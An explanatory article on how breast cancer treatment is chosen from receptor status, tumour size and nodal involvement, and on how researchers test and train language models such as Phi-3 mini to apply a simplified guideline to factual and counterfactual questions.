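# How Language Models Reason About Cancer Treatment Selection, and Which Errors Matter

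## How tumour type, size and lymph nodes decide treatment

Treatment selection means choosing which treatments a cancer patient should have, and in what order. Doctors choose with the help of written guidelines, which link facts about the patient and the tumour to treatments. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also recommend treatments from a short description of a patient. Researchers have begun to measure how often those recommendations follow the guidelines, whether they change when the facts change, and which mistakes would harm patients. Breast cancer suits these tests well because early-stage treatment depends largely on the tumour's type, its size, and whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes.

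### The three facts

A breast tumour's type depends mainly on its receptor status, which a pathologist determines from a tissue sample. Some breast cancer cells have receptors for the hormones oestrogen (ER) or progesterone (PR), and those hormones can make the cancer grow. Others have too much HER2, a protein that makes cells divide. *Invasive Breast Cancer* (2025), the patient edition of a guideline from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), gives the cut-offs. A tumour is ER-positive if at least 1% of its cells have the receptor. It is HER2-positive if a staining test scores 3+ and HER2-negative if the score is 0 or 1. A score of 2+ requires a second test, which counts copies of the HER2 gene.

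Most patients with breast cancer have tumours with hormone receptors and without excess HER2. These patients made up 80% of a French cohort of 190,980 in *Small Triple-Negative and HER2-Positive Early Breast Cancer* (Houvenaeghel, Sabiani and colleagues, 2026). About 10% had HER2-positive tumours, with or without hormone receptors, and a little under 10% had triple-negative tumours, which lack both hormone receptors (ER and PR) and excess HER2. Tumour type determines which drugs are options. Hormone therapy, which blocks oestrogen or lowers its production, is for tumours with hormone receptors, and HER2-targeted drugs such as trastuzumab are for HER2-positive tumours. Triple-negative tumours have neither target, so doctors rely on chemotherapy, sometimes with an immunotherapy drug.

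Tumours are classed from T1 to T4, mainly by size. T1 covers tumours up to 2 cm, T2 those up to 5 cm, and T3 anything larger. T4 covers tumours of any size that have grown into the chest wall or the skin. Because treatment changes within T1, it is divided into T1a (up to 0.5 cm), T1b (up to 1 cm) and T1c (up to 2 cm).

Nodal involvement means cancer in the lymph nodes near the tumour, usually those in the armpit. Before treatment, doctors check for it by touch and ultrasound, and they take a needle biopsy of any suspicious node. The surgeon later removes one or more nodes for a pathologist to examine, and the results can differ from the earlier checks. The ASCO Post's *Conundrums in Treating HER2-Positive Early Breast Cancer* describes two international cohorts of HER2-positive patients whose nodes had looked clear before surgery. Surgery revealed involved nodes in 10% of those with tumours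 up to 1 cm and 26% of those with tumours over 1 cm and up to 2 cm. Treatment decisions made before surgery therefore rely on a nodal status that may turn out to be wrong.

### What each treatment does

Surgery removes either the tumour and some surrounding tissue (lumpectomy) or the whole breast (mastectomy). A pathologist then examines the removed tissue to determine the final tumour size and lymph node status. Radiotherapy kills cancer cells that surgery may have left in the breast, chest wall or nearby nodes. Most patients have it after a lumpectomy, but after a mastectomy the decision depends on the nodes and tumour size. Systemic therapy uses drugs that act throughout the body, so it can reach cancer cells that have already spread. It includes chemotherapy, hormone therapy, HER2-targeted therapy and immunotherapy.

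Most patients receive several of these, and doctors must also choose the order. Drugs given after surgery (adjuvant therapy) are meant to kill cancer cells left behind. Drugs given before surgery (neoadjuvant therapy) can shrink the tumour, and the tissue the surgeon removes then shows how well they worked, which doctors can't learn if they operate first. A HER2-positive patient with no cancer left in that tissue usually continues with trastuzumab, while one with residual cancer switches to a stronger HER2-targeted drug.

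### One patient through the guideline

NCCN revises its breast cancer guideline several times a year. The patient edition follows Version 3.2025, dated 18 March 2025. Consultant360's *Timeline Snapshot* dates Version 5.2025 to November 2025 and Version 2.2026 to January 2026, when NCCN widened the group of low-risk patients who can skip the surgical check of their lymph nodes. Flaum, McShane and Yeung (2026) set out the HER2-positive branch in *Neoadjuvant/Adjuvant Treatment of Early-Stage Breast Cancer with SABCS Updates*, slides for an NCCN congress on 13 February 2026.

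A woman might have a 0.8 cm tumour with a HER2 score of 3+, no hormone receptors and clear nodes on ultrasound. Her receptor status is considered first, and it calls for HER2-targeted therapy with chemotherapy and rules out hormone therapy. Tumour size and nodes then determine whether surgery or drug treatment comes first. For small, node-negative, HER2-positive tumours, Flaum and colleagues put surgery first, followed by paclitaxel (a chemotherapy drug) and trastuzumab. In practice, that means twelve weekly doses of paclitaxel and a year of trastuzumab. For larger or node-positive tumours, they put the drugs before surgery.

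The slides don't say what size counts as "small". Houvenaeghel and colleagues give the figures for HER2-positive disease in their July 2026 summary of international guidelines. *Unveiling the paradigm shift* (Gouveia, Scaranti and colleagues, 2025), a review of treatment for small tumours, gives the lower cut-offs for triple-negative disease and reports both the NCCN and European positions.

| Tumour size and nodes | HER2-positive | Triple-negative |
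|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 cm, nodes clear | Surgery first; drugs case by case | Surgery first; usually no chemotherapy |
| 0.6–1 cm, nodes clear | Surgery first, then chemotherapy and trastuzumab | Surgery first; consider chemotherapy (NCCN) or give it (European guidelines) |
| 1.1–2 cm, nodes clear | Usually surgery first; drugs first is an option | Usually surgery first; drugs first is an option |
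| Over 2 cm, or nodes involved | Drugs first | Drugs first |

A fact is deciding if changing it, with everything else fixed, would change the assigned treatment. Which facts are deciding depends on the patient. The woman with the 0.8 cm tumour is in the second row. If her nodes had been involved, or her tumour had been 3 cm, the drugs would have come first. If the tumour had been HER2-negative, she would not have been assigned trastuzumab, and chemotherapy would have been open to discussion. A tumour of 0.9 cm would not have changed her treatment. For someone with a 3 cm tumour and involved nodes, neither fact decides the order by itself, because either one is enough to put the drugs first.

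A difference of a few millimetres can change whether chemotherapy is recommended. Gouveia and colleagues report that NCCN does not recommend chemotherapy for a triple-negative tumour of 0.5 cm or less, except in selected high-risk cases such as a young patient with a high-grade tumour (one whose cells look very abnormal). But Houvenaeghel and colleagues report that if the pathologist finds a cancer deposit in a lymph node, even one of 2 mm or less, chemotherapy is usually advised whatever the tumour's size.

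Published thresholds also differ, for example for a 1.3 cm triple-negative tumour with clear nodes. The review *Therapy of early breast cancer* makes chemotherapy before surgery the standard above 1 cm. *Guidance for Canadian Breast Cancer Practice*, a 2025 national consensus, says only that doctors could consider it between 1 and 2 cm, and cites an expert review from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) that favours surgery first up to 1.5 cm. A language model that answers "surgery first" for this patient agrees with the ASCO review but conflicts with *Therapy of early breast cancer*, so anyone scoring models on guideline-following has to name the guideline.

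For the most common tumour type, these three facts do not fully determine treatment. A patient with a small, node-negative tumour that has hormone receptors and no excess HER2 will normally have hormone therapy, but whether to add chemotherapy can depend on a test of 21 genes in the tumour. Gouveia and colleagues describe a retrospective study of 237 such patients with tumours of 0.6–1 cm, in which specialists changed 18.6% of their treatment plans after seeing the gene score, nearly always by adding chemotherapy.

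### Why she gets the treatment, and what it does for her

"Why did this woman get paclitaxel and trastuzumab?" can be a question about the assignment rule, which maps facts about a patient to the treatment the guideline gives. Under that rule, she got them because her tumour was HER2-positive, over 0.5 cm and node-negative. The question can also be about how the drugs affect her survival, and nobody has a firm answer to that. The major chemotherapy trials excluded node-negative tumours of 1 cm or less, and Gouveia and colleagues find no trial that confirms a benefit from chemotherapy with trastuzumab over no drug treatment at this size. The main evidence for her regimen is the APT trial, in which all 410 patients received it. They did well, but the trial had no untreated group to compare them with.

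Guideline panels write treatment rules that they hope will benefit patients. Pooled trials of chemotherapy in early breast cancer found a relative benefit regardless of tumour size or nodal status, but the absolute benefit depended on the patient's risk of recurrence. A drug that prevents a fifth of recurrences prevents recurrence in 2 of every 100 patients whose risk is 10%, and in 6 of every 100 whose risk is 30%. Nodal involvement raises this risk, which is a good reason for guidelines to recommend stronger treatment when nodes are involved.

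The American Cancer Society's *Treatment of Breast Cancer Stages I-III* tells patients that the further a cancer has spread, the more treatment they will probably need. Sicker patients are therefore more likely to be treated, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make the treatment look useless or harmful. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

In a French cohort of HER2-positive patients in the review by Houvenaeghel and colleagues, doctors gave chemotherapy to 702 of 1,047 patients with clear nodes and to 512 of 546 with node deposits larger than 2 mm. Across these two groups, 42% of treated patients had involved nodes, compared with 9% of untreated patients. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of node-negative and 30% of node-positive patients relapsed without chemotherapy, and chemotherapy prevented a fifth of relapses in both groups, about 15% of treated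 patients would relapse, compared with about 12% of untreated patients. Chemotherapy would look harmful even though it helped both groups.

The bias can also make treatment look more effective than it is. In the same cohort, after adjustment for tumour features, the odds of receiving chemotherapy were less than a twentieth as high for patients aged 75 and over as for those aged 40 and under, and older patients are also more likely to die of other causes. The same bias could affect a comparison in The ASCO Post, where 83% of patients who had trastuzumab, with or without chemotherapy, were alive and free of invasive disease at five years, against 76% of those who had neither. The oncologist Sara Hurvitz sees the gap as a reason to consider treatment even for small tumours in patients who are healthy enough. She may be right, but if doctors were already choosing healthier patients for treatment,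 some of the gap came from those patients' better health.

Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that someone recorded. A 2026 meta-analysis of small, node-negative triple-negative tumours, cited by Houvenaeghel and colleagues, linked chemotherapy to roughly half the death rate at 0.6–1 cm (a hazard ratio of 0.51) and to no survival benefit at 0.5 cm or less (1.24, where above 1 means more deaths among the treated). Chemotherapy may not help patients with the smallest tumours, but guidelines also reserve it at that size for young patients and those with high-grade tumours, and this selection alone could push the ratio above 1. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy in Lymph Node‐Negative, T1 Triple‐Negative Breast Cancer* describes the retrospective studies as conflicting and notes the lack of a randomised trial.

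### Factual and counterfactual questions

A structural causal model makes the difference between the two questions exact. It is a set of equations in which each variable is computed from its causes. Two lines are enough for a simplified version of the last row of the table:

```
drugs first        = yes if tumour > 2 cm or nodes involved, otherwise no
alive at ten years = f(drugs first, tumour size, nodes, everything else)
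```

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening on the nodes or the tumour size shows, in the top line, how they affect the assignment of treatment. The effect of the treatment itself appears in the bottom line when we intervene on "drugs first". A randomised trial carries out this second kind of intervention on real people by assigning treatment by chance instead of by the guideline. Size and nodes are confounders because they appear in both lines. The guideline is enough to compute the top line but not the bottom one, because no guideline contains *f*.

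A factual question asks about the treatment the patient should get as described, such as whether a woman with a 0.8 cm tumour and clear nodes should have drugs first (she should not). A counterfactual question changes one stated fact about the same patient, such as whether she would have had drugs first if her nodes had been involved (she would). *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests language models with such pairs, including pairs about a simplified breast cancer guideline. The other stated facts must stay fixed, even if they are correlated with the one that changes. In a US registry, for example, 2.6% of patients with tumours up to 0.5 cm had involved nodes, against 21.6% of those with tumours between 2 and 5 cm. Someone who learns that a tumour measures 3 cm should therefore suspect the nodes, but a counterfactual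 question that changes only the size keeps them clear.

A language model learns to predict how text continues from a very large body of text, and its developers then train it further to answer questions. This training doesn't guarantee that the model reaches a correct recommendation by applying a rule. Texts on HER2-positive breast cancer mention trastuzumab so often that a model could name the right drug from the words "HER2-positive" alone, without using the 0.8 cm size or the clear nodes. Hüyük and colleagues call this recall and distinguish it from reasoning, which has to handle interventions and counterfactuals. Ordinary test scores mix the two. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on questions built from NCCN decision trees and found that their ranking correlated with their scores on a medical knowledge exam (rank correlation 0.85) and on a test of following instructions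 (0.71). Recall is also risky because NCCN keeps its guidelines behind a login and revises them often, so what a model has learned may be second-hand or out of date. Changing one fact about the patient is a better test, because a model that responds only to "HER2-positive" will give the same plan whether or not the nodes are involved. However, the medical literature also covers many node-positive patients, so a model may simply recall the answer for the altered patient too.

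## A simplified breast cancer guideline written as equations

The treatment table in the previous section has entries such as "case by case" and "usually surgery first", so it can't settle every question about every patient. Hüyük and colleagues wrote a much simpler breast cancer guideline as a structural causal model, which gives one answer to each question. They took the rules from a treatment algorithm by MD Anderson Cancer Center, a cancer hospital in Texas, and the mix of patients from published statistics. The equations cover only how treatment is assigned, not how it affects survival.

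### The equations

For each patient, the simulation first randomly draws two receptor results, one for hormone receptors (ER and PR count as one) and one for HER2. These results define her tumour's type, which determines the distribution her tumour size is drawn from and the probability that her lymph nodes are involved.

| Type | Hormone receptors | HER2 | Share of patients | Mean size (standard deviation) | Nodes involved |
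|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal A | Positive | Negative | 50% | 3.07 cm (2.22) | 86/251 (34%) |
| Luminal B | Positive | Positive | 15% | 2.96 cm (1.45) | 35/79 (44%) |
| Enriched | Negative | Positive | 20% | 2.42 cm (1.03) | 18/32 (56%) |
| Basal | Negative | Negative | 15% | 3.32 cm (3.64) | 41/99 (41%) |

Sizes follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The treatment rules use only whether the tumour reaches 1 cm (T) and whether the nodes are involved (N):

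```
T       = yes if size ≥ 1 cm, otherwise no
N       = yes if nodes involved, otherwise no

surgery = yes                    for luminal A
          (not T) and (not N)    for luminal B, enriched and basal

therapy = no                     for luminal A
          T or N                 for luminal B
          T                      for enriched and basal
```

"Therapy" means radiotherapy or chemotherapy, which the equations don't separate.

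The prompt to the language model explains the four types and their rules in ordinary English, without the equations, and then describes a patient named Jane by her receptor results, her tumour size in centimetres and the state of her nodes. The two factual questions are whether she will undergo surgery and whether she will undergo therapy. Each counterfactual question is whether she would have undergone one of these treatments if one fact had been the opposite, for example if she had been HER2-positive or if the tumour had been smaller than 1 cm. There are four facts to change and two treatments, so each patient yields eight counterfactual questions.

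### Exact answers and endless patients

With the equations, a program can switch N from yes to no and recompute the treatment. A medical record contains only one set of facts and one treatment plan, so someone would have to ask the doctors what they would have advised if the nodes had been clear, and they might disagree. Using the equations also means that experts don't have to mark the answers and that real patients' data isn't put at risk. The question states the rules, so a language model doesn't need to have read the latest version of any guideline.

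A program can generate as many new patients as researchers want, but the rules depend on only four yes-or-no facts, so there are only sixteen kinds of patient. A patient whose tumour measures 3.4 cm instead of 3.1 cm, for example, is still the same kind. A language model could memorise the sixteen answers during training, and testing it on newly generated patients wouldn't expose this. Hüyük and colleagues raise the same objection to testing a model only on the cause and effect it trained on, so they test it on other pairs too.

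An ordinary program can evaluate equations this simple, so in principle a language model would only need to translate the English rules into equations. Hüyük and colleagues tried this translation step with Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft language model, after showing it one worked example about sweets at a party. Its variables were sensible, but it defined several of them twice. If the last definition of each variable counts, the equations assign every patient surgery without therapy.

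### Working patients through

The woman from the previous section had a 0.8 cm HER2-positive tumour, no hormone receptors and clear nodes. In the simplified guideline, her type is "enriched" and T and N are both "no", so she gets surgery and no therapy, whereas the real guideline adds paclitaxel and trastuzumab. If her tumour had been 3 cm, she would have had therapy and no surgery. If she had been HER2-negative, her type would have been "basal", but the same rules would have applied.

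If her lymph nodes were involved, she would no longer get surgery, which requires both a small tumour and clear nodes. She wouldn't get therapy either, because for her type it depends only on tumour size, and hers is under 1 cm. The equations would leave a woman with cancer in her lymph nodes untreated, which no real guideline would advise. If her tumour had hormone receptors, it would be luminal B, and the involved nodes would be enough for her to get therapy.

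The gap comes from a mismatch between the surgery and therapy rules. For luminal B, "T or N" is the exact opposite of "(not T) and (not N)", so every patient gets one treatment or the other. For enriched and basal tumours, the surgery rule depends on nodal status but the therapy rule doesn't, so patients with small node-positive tumours get neither. The English version has the same gap, because it recommends therapy for enriched and basal tumours only if they are larger than 1 cm, "even if there is nodal involvement". So a language model that answers "no" to both treatments for this woman has followed the rules correctly.

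We calculate from the printed equations that about 54% of simulated patients get surgery, 44% get therapy, 2.6% get neither and none get both. A second flaw is that the equations draw tumour sizes from a bell curve, which has no lower limit, so about 7% of simulated patients have a tumour of negative size. The share is 18% among basal patients, whose tumour sizes vary most. The printed equations don't remove these negative sizes, although the program that generated the patients may have done so. If it redrew every negative size, the share of patients who get neither treatment would fall to about 1.5%.

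### How often each fact decides treatment

The table gives the share of simulated patients for whom each fact is a deciding fact, calculated from the printed equations.

| Fact reversed | Therapy changes | Surgery changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone receptors | 54% | 57% |
| HER2 | 58% | 58% |
| Size (under 1 cm, or 1 cm and over) | 43% | 26% |
| Nodes | 1.3% | 6.9% |

Tumour size determines therapy for all enriched and basal patients (35% of the total) and for luminal B patients with clear nodes (another 8%). Node status determines therapy only for the very few luminal B patients with tumours under 1 cm.

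This makes the therapy question a poor test of whether a language model uses the nodes. A model that ignored them but otherwise applied the rules perfectly would correctly answer the factual therapy question for 99.4% of patients and the counterfactual question that reverses the nodes for 99.3%. Hüyük and colleagues drew 100 patients for each cause-and-effect pair in their training data. A random sample of that size contains, on average, about one patient whose nodes decide therapy, and roughly a quarter of such samples contain none. A better test would deliberately select such patients. Correcting the rule would also help. With "T or N" for all three types, nobody would go untreated and nodes would decide therapy for 6.9% of patients.

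The percentages also depend on the mix of patients. HER2-positive tumours make up 35% of the simulated cases but about 10% of the French cohort described earlier, while tumours classed as luminal A here make up 50% of the simulated cases and 80% of the cohort. Treatment for luminal A never depends on tumour size or nodes. In a population like the French one, treatment could therefore depend on size for at most a fifth of patients.

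### Two readings of "had she been HER2-positive"

Because tumour size depends on cancer type in these equations, a question that changes a receptor is ambiguous. For example, suppose a basal patient with a 0.8 cm tumour and clear nodes gets surgery. If we ask whether she would have had surgery had she been HER2-positive, we could mean that her tumour stays at 0.8 cm or that its size changes with the type.

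Under one reading, her tumour's type becomes enriched, but its size stays at 0.8 cm, her nodes are unchanged, and she still has surgery.

The other reading treats size as a consequence of type and lets it change. Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, describe the usual three-step procedure for such a calculation, known as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction works out the random part of what happened to this patient, which here means how far her tumour was from the average for its type. Action sets HER2 to positive. Prediction recomputes everything that depends on HER2, using the same random part:

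```
random term        = (0.8 − 3.32) / 3.64    = −0.69
size if enriched   = 2.42 + 1.03 × (−0.69)  = 1.7 cm
```

At 1.7 cm she gets therapy and no surgery, so the two readings give opposite answers. The same calculation changes the size of any basal tumour between 0 and 1 cm to roughly 1.5 to 1.8 cm, so the readings disagree about therapy for every basal patient with a tumour that small.

The nodes are also a problem for the second reading, because the printed equations give only probabilities. A change from basal to enriched raises the probability of involved nodes from 41% to 56%, so some patients with clear nodes would have had involved ones, but the equations don't determine which.

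Hüyük and colleagues don't state which reading they used. Their general definition recomputes the effect from the changed cause and the patient's random inputs, which points to the second reading if size is an effect of type. But the question gives Jane's tumor size and nodes as known facts, and it leaves out the averages and spreads that a language model would need to calculate the 1.7 cm in the second reading. The question can be answered only under the first reading, so the answer key is very probably based on that reading, and the percentages in the table above use it.

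The second reading also produces nonsense in the other direction. An enriched tumour of 0.8 cm is 1.57 standard deviations below the enriched average, and a basal tumour the same number of standard deviations below the basal average would measure −2.4 cm. The first reading is also closer to what a doctor would want to know, which is how the plan for a tumour already measured depends on the HER2 result.

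### Where the equations depart from real guidelines

The equations differ most from real practice in treating surgery and therapy as alternatives. Most patients with early breast cancer have both, and for a 3 cm HER2-positive tumour the real choice is which comes first. The equations may be a simplified version of that choice. *Tumor size estimation of the breast cancer molecular subtypes using imaging techniques* (Sezgin, Apaydin and colleagues, 2020), one of the sources for the simulation's statistics, describes size as a major factor in whether doctors operate first or give chemotherapy first. If "therapy" meant "drugs first", many of the assignments would look reasonable. But the test question is whether Jane will undergo surgery at all, and the answer marked correct for a 3 cm HER2-positive tumour is "no".

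The equations leave out hormone therapy, the standard drug treatment for luminal A tumours, which half of the simulated patients have. A luminal A patient with a 6 cm tumour and involved nodes gets only surgery. The equations also omit HER2-targeted drugs, which explains how HER2-positive and HER2-negative tumours without hormone receptors can share the same rules. Age, tumour grade and the gene test that can settle whether to add chemotherapy are missing too. Within each tumour type, the equations treat tumour size and node involvement as independent, so a 0.4 cm tumour is as likely to have involved nodes as a 6 cm one.

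The four types are cruder than their names suggest. In *Race, Breast Cancer Subtypes, and Survival in the Carolina Breast Cancer Study*, another of the simulation's sources, Carey, Perou and colleagues (2006) define luminal A and B by these same receptor results. But they warn that only 30% to 50% of luminal B tumours are HER2-positive, so their definition counts the rest as luminal A. Finer classifications use Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells, to tell these tumours from luminal A. *Molecular breast cancer subtypes and therapies in a public hospital*, for example, classifies a HER2-negative tumour with hormone receptors as luminal A if no more than 14% of its cells have Ki-67, and as luminal B above that.

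The difference affects many patients. *Multiparametric MRI Features of Breast Cancer Molecular Subtypes* describes 344 patients, of whom 89 had luminal A tumours and 168 had HER2-negative luminal B tumours. The equations would classify all 257 as luminal A and assign them surgery alone. By the finer classification, this would misclassify about two thirds of them, the patients with the faster-growing luminal B tumours.

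### What a wrong answer can mean

A wrong answer has at least three possible explanations. The most obvious one, which researchers want to measure, is that the language model failed to apply a rule it had just read.

The language model may have followed medical practice instead of the stated rule. If asked whether a woman with a 3 cm luminal B tumour will undergo surgery, it might answer "yes" because nearly all such women do, even though the test counts that answer as an error. A later section covers experiments that deliberately create this conflict by giving language models false medical premises.

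It may also have read the English rules more strictly than the equations do. The text says all luminal A patients should undergo surgery and doesn't mention therapy, which the equations treat as "no therapy". For luminal B, the text recommends surgery if the tumour is small and the nodes are clear. It doesn't rule out surgery in other cases, but the equations do. A reader could reasonably answer that the rules don't settle the matter, but the scoring allows only yes or no.

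The pattern of errors can help separate these explanations. For a luminal B patient with a 3 cm tumour and involved nodes, the stated rule and ordinary practice both support therapy, so conflicting medical knowledge is unlikely to explain a "no". The rule and practice do conflict on surgery for the same patient. If a language model makes most of its mistakes on questions with such a conflict, its medical knowledge is probably interfering. Mistakes spread evenly across both kinds of question would suggest that the model is failing to apply the rules.

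These errors don't measure harm, because the test has no real patient and some of the answers it counts as correct are bad medicine. A perfect score would show only that a language model can apply a short set of stated rules to four facts and keep track when one of them changes, not that it can choose cancer treatment. A model that lacks even that rule-following skill can't be trusted with a real guideline, which has many more facts and exceptions.

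### Simulated patients written by a language model

Bynum and Cho also simulate breast cancer patients, but they specify only which variables can influence which. A language model supplies the relationships that Hüyük and colleagues wrote by hand. For each variable, the model reads the relevant earlier facts as ordinary sentences and assigns a probability to each permitted continuation, and a program then draws one at random. The 14 variables begin with age, end with one of four drug treatment plans, and do not include tumour size or nodal involvement.

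Bynum and Cho study how a patient's treatment plan is affected by PD-L1, a protein that can help a tumour escape the immune system. The program keeps each patient's earlier facts, so it can generate her plan once with low PD-L1 and once with high. They need both versions to test statistical methods for estimating causal effects. The relationships don't have to be medically correct for these tests, because a method only has to recover whatever effect the simulation contains.

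The simulated treatment choices would be a poor answer key for treatment selection. One sample patient, generated from the language model's own probabilities, is a 65-year-old woman whose tumour has high levels of hormone receptors, no excess HER2 and low PD-L1. The simulation gave her the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab, even though an aromatase inhibitor, a standard hormone therapy, was among the four options. The choices also depend on which language model generates them. With GPT-2, a 2019 model, higher PD-L1 had no average effect on the probability of choosing the HER2-targeted drugs trastuzumab and pertuzumab, but with the newer Llama-3-8b it always raised that probability.

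## How a small language model answered questions about the simplified guideline

Hüyük and colleagues tested and then trained Phi-3 mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model from 2024, on the simplified guideline. Before this training, it got about a quarter of the answers wrong, even though every question stated the rules. Training on one fact and one treatment removed nearly all the errors for that combination. Training on a different fact helped much less, and training on the other treatment left the model worse than before.

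### Scoring a pair of answers

Each patient comes with a factual question and a counterfactual one. Let Y be the correct answer for the patient as described, Y* the correct answer with one fact reversed, and Ŷ and Ŷ* the model's answers. The simplest scores count mistakes:

```
factual error rate        = share of patients with Ŷ ≠ Y
counterfactual error rate = share of patients with Ŷ* ≠ Y*
average error rate        = (factual + counterfactual) / 2
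```

Error rates don't show whether a model can tell why a patient gets a treatment. Suppose a woman with involved nodes gets therapy. To judge correctly that the nodes were the reason, a model has to say both that she gets therapy and that she wouldn't have got it with clear nodes. The involved nodes were then necessary for her therapy. For a woman with clear nodes and no therapy, involved nodes would be sufficient if they would have brought her therapy. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned these two ideas into probabilities:

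```
probability of necessity   = P(no treatment without the fact | fact present, treatment given)
probability of sufficiency = P(treatment with the fact | fact absent, treatment not given)
```

González and Nori's *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) computed the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency from a language model's answers and compared them with the true values. One test asked which whole numbers from 1 to 400 are divisible by 6 and treated divisibility by 3 as the cause. No number is divisible by 6 unless it is divisible by 3, so the probability of necessity is 1. Half of the numbers that aren't divisible by 3 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.5. GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 for necessity and 0.505 for sufficiency. On a similar test with the numbers 1 to 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the direct questions almost perfectly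 but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong.

The trouble with comparing probabilities is that opposite mistakes can cancel out. González and Nori therefore reported error rates alongside them. Hüyük and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, replaced the two kinds of score with one that judges each patient separately. For necessity, the verdict on a patient is:

```
necessary       if fact present, treatment given, and Y* = no
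not necessary   if fact present, treatment given, and Y* = yes
not applicable  otherwise

necessity inconsistency rate = share of patients for whom the verdict from the
                               model's answers differs from the true verdict
```

The sufficiency inconsistency rate works the same way for patients who have neither the fact nor the treatment. Two more rates cover everyone else. Absent necessity concerns whether patients who get the treatment without the fact would have been denied it with the fact. Absent sufficiency concerns whether patients who have the fact but don't get the treatment would have got it without the fact. The paper's wording could be read as swapping these last two names, but the published rates rule that out, because 71% of patients would then have to have the fact and 69% would have to lack it. The average inconsistency rate is the mean of all four.

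The "inconsistency" measure compares a model's verdicts with the correct ones. The name is slightly misleading, because a model can score badly without contradicting itself.

Here are five patients, with nodal involvement as the fact and therapy as the treatment.

| Patient | Tumour | Nodes | Therapy? | Therapy with the opposite nodes? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Luminal B, 0.8 cm | Involved | Yes | No | Involved nodes were necessary |
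| B | Enriched, 3 cm | Involved | Yes | Yes | Involved nodes were not necessary |
| C | Luminal B, 0.8 cm | Clear | No | Yes | Involved nodes would be sufficient |
| D | Luminal A, 2 cm | Involved | No | No | Clear nodes would not bring therapy |
| E | Basal, 3 cm | Clear | Yes | Yes | Involved nodes would not stop therapy |

Only patients A and B had involved nodes and received therapy. The nodes were necessary for the therapy in one of them, so the true probability of necessity is 50%. Three imaginary models each get two of the ten answers wrong.

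| Model | Wrong answers | Factual errors | Counterfactual errors | Probability of necessity | Patients misjudged | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both for A | 20% | 20% | 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | Factual for A, counterfactual for E | 20% | 20% | 0% | 2 | 15% |
| 3 | Counterfactual for A and for B | 0% | 40% | 50% | 2 | 10% |

Models 1 and 2 have the same error rate, but Model 2's errors are spread over two patients, so it gets both wrong. Model 3 has exactly the right probability of necessity, but it is wrong about both patients used to calculate it. Patient A's therapy depended on the nodes and patient B's did not, and Model 3 reverses the two.

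The average inconsistency rate gives factual mistakes double weight. A wrong factual answer puts a patient into the wrong one of the four groups, which makes two verdicts wrong, while a wrong counterfactual answer on its own makes only one wrong. Models 1 and 3 therefore get the same average, although Model 3 misjudges twice as many patients.

### Three kinds of feedback

Every training method starts with a program that picks a patient at random, writes both questions about her, and computes both correct answers from the equations. The methods differ in how they use those answers.

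Supervised feedback trains Phi-3 mini to reproduce a correct answer. To produce that answer, a second language model, Llama 3 8B, receives the question with the correct "Yes" or "No" and completes the sentence.

Preference-based feedback trains Phi-3 mini on its own answers. The model answers each question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and Llama 3 8B classifies each answer as yes or no. The program pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then makes the correct answer in each pair more likely relative to the incorrect one. If all ten answers to a question agree, no pairs can be formed, so that question adds nothing to the training, even if all ten answers are wrong.

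Causal consistency feedback also relies on preferences, but it ranks whole conversations. Phi-3 mini answers the factual question and then, in the same conversation, the counterfactual one. The program gives the conversation one point for each correct verdict out of four and marks higher-scoring conversations as preferred. The definitions imply that two correct answers earn four points and that a correct factual answer with a wrong counterfactual one earns three. A conversation with a wrong factual answer earns two whether or not the counterfactual answer is correct, so a correct counterfactual answer raises the score only when the factual answer is also correct.

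For comparison, Hüyük and colleagues also trained versions of the model on factual questions alone. They drew 100 patients for each combination of fact and treatment, sampled ten answers to every question, and repeated each experiment five times.

### Results on the trained combination

The breast cancer test must have reversed the fact about tumour size. Necessity inconsistencies can occur only in patients who have the reversed fact, so their rate cannot exceed the share of patients who have it. One trained model had a published rate of 70.6%. Among the simulated patients, 84% have a tumour of at least 1 cm, but only 65% have hormone receptors, 41% have involved nodes and 35% are HER2-positive. The mistakes also occur in the patients one would expect if the questions were about surgery rather than therapy.

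The program probably kept the negative tumour sizes described in the previous section. The same model misjudged sufficiency for 16% of patients, all of whom must have had tumours under 1 cm. Under the equations, 16% of patients have tumours that small if the program keeps negative sizes, but only 9% do if it redraws them.

| Training | Factual errors | Counterfactual errors | Both answers right |
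|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 28.9% | 55% |
| Supervised, factual questions only | 3.1% | 20.8% | 77% |
| Supervised, both kinds of question | 1.6% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Preferences, factual questions only | 10.8% | 28.6% | 66% |
| Preferences, both kinds of question | 12.5% | 8.7% | 83% |
| Causal consistency | 9.6% | 5.2% | 87% |

The paper doesn't report the last column, but it can be calculated from the paper's inconsistency rates because they count factual mistakes twice. Before training, the model answered both questions correctly for only 55% of patients, so it was wrong almost half the time about why a woman did or didn't get surgery.

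Causal consistency feedback beat ordinary preference training on both factual and counterfactual questions, but supervised training beat both methods by a wide margin. This may be because supervised training supplies a correct answer to every question, while the preference methods depend on Phi-3 mini to produce one itself. Supervised training on factual questions alone left the counterfactual error rate at 20.8%. Training on twice as many patients didn't help, with an error rate of 21.4%.

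### What factual training may have taught

After supervised training on factual questions, Phi-3 mini had error rates of 3.1% on the factual question and 20.8% with the tumour size reversed. A model would score almost the same with a very simple rule that ignores tumour size and nodes and chooses surgery only for luminal A patients. It would answer the factual question wrongly only for patients of the other three types with tumours under 1 cm and clear nodes, who make up 3.8% of simulated patients. With the size reversed, it would be wrong for patients of those types whose actual tumour is 1 cm or more and whose nodes are clear, another 22.1%.

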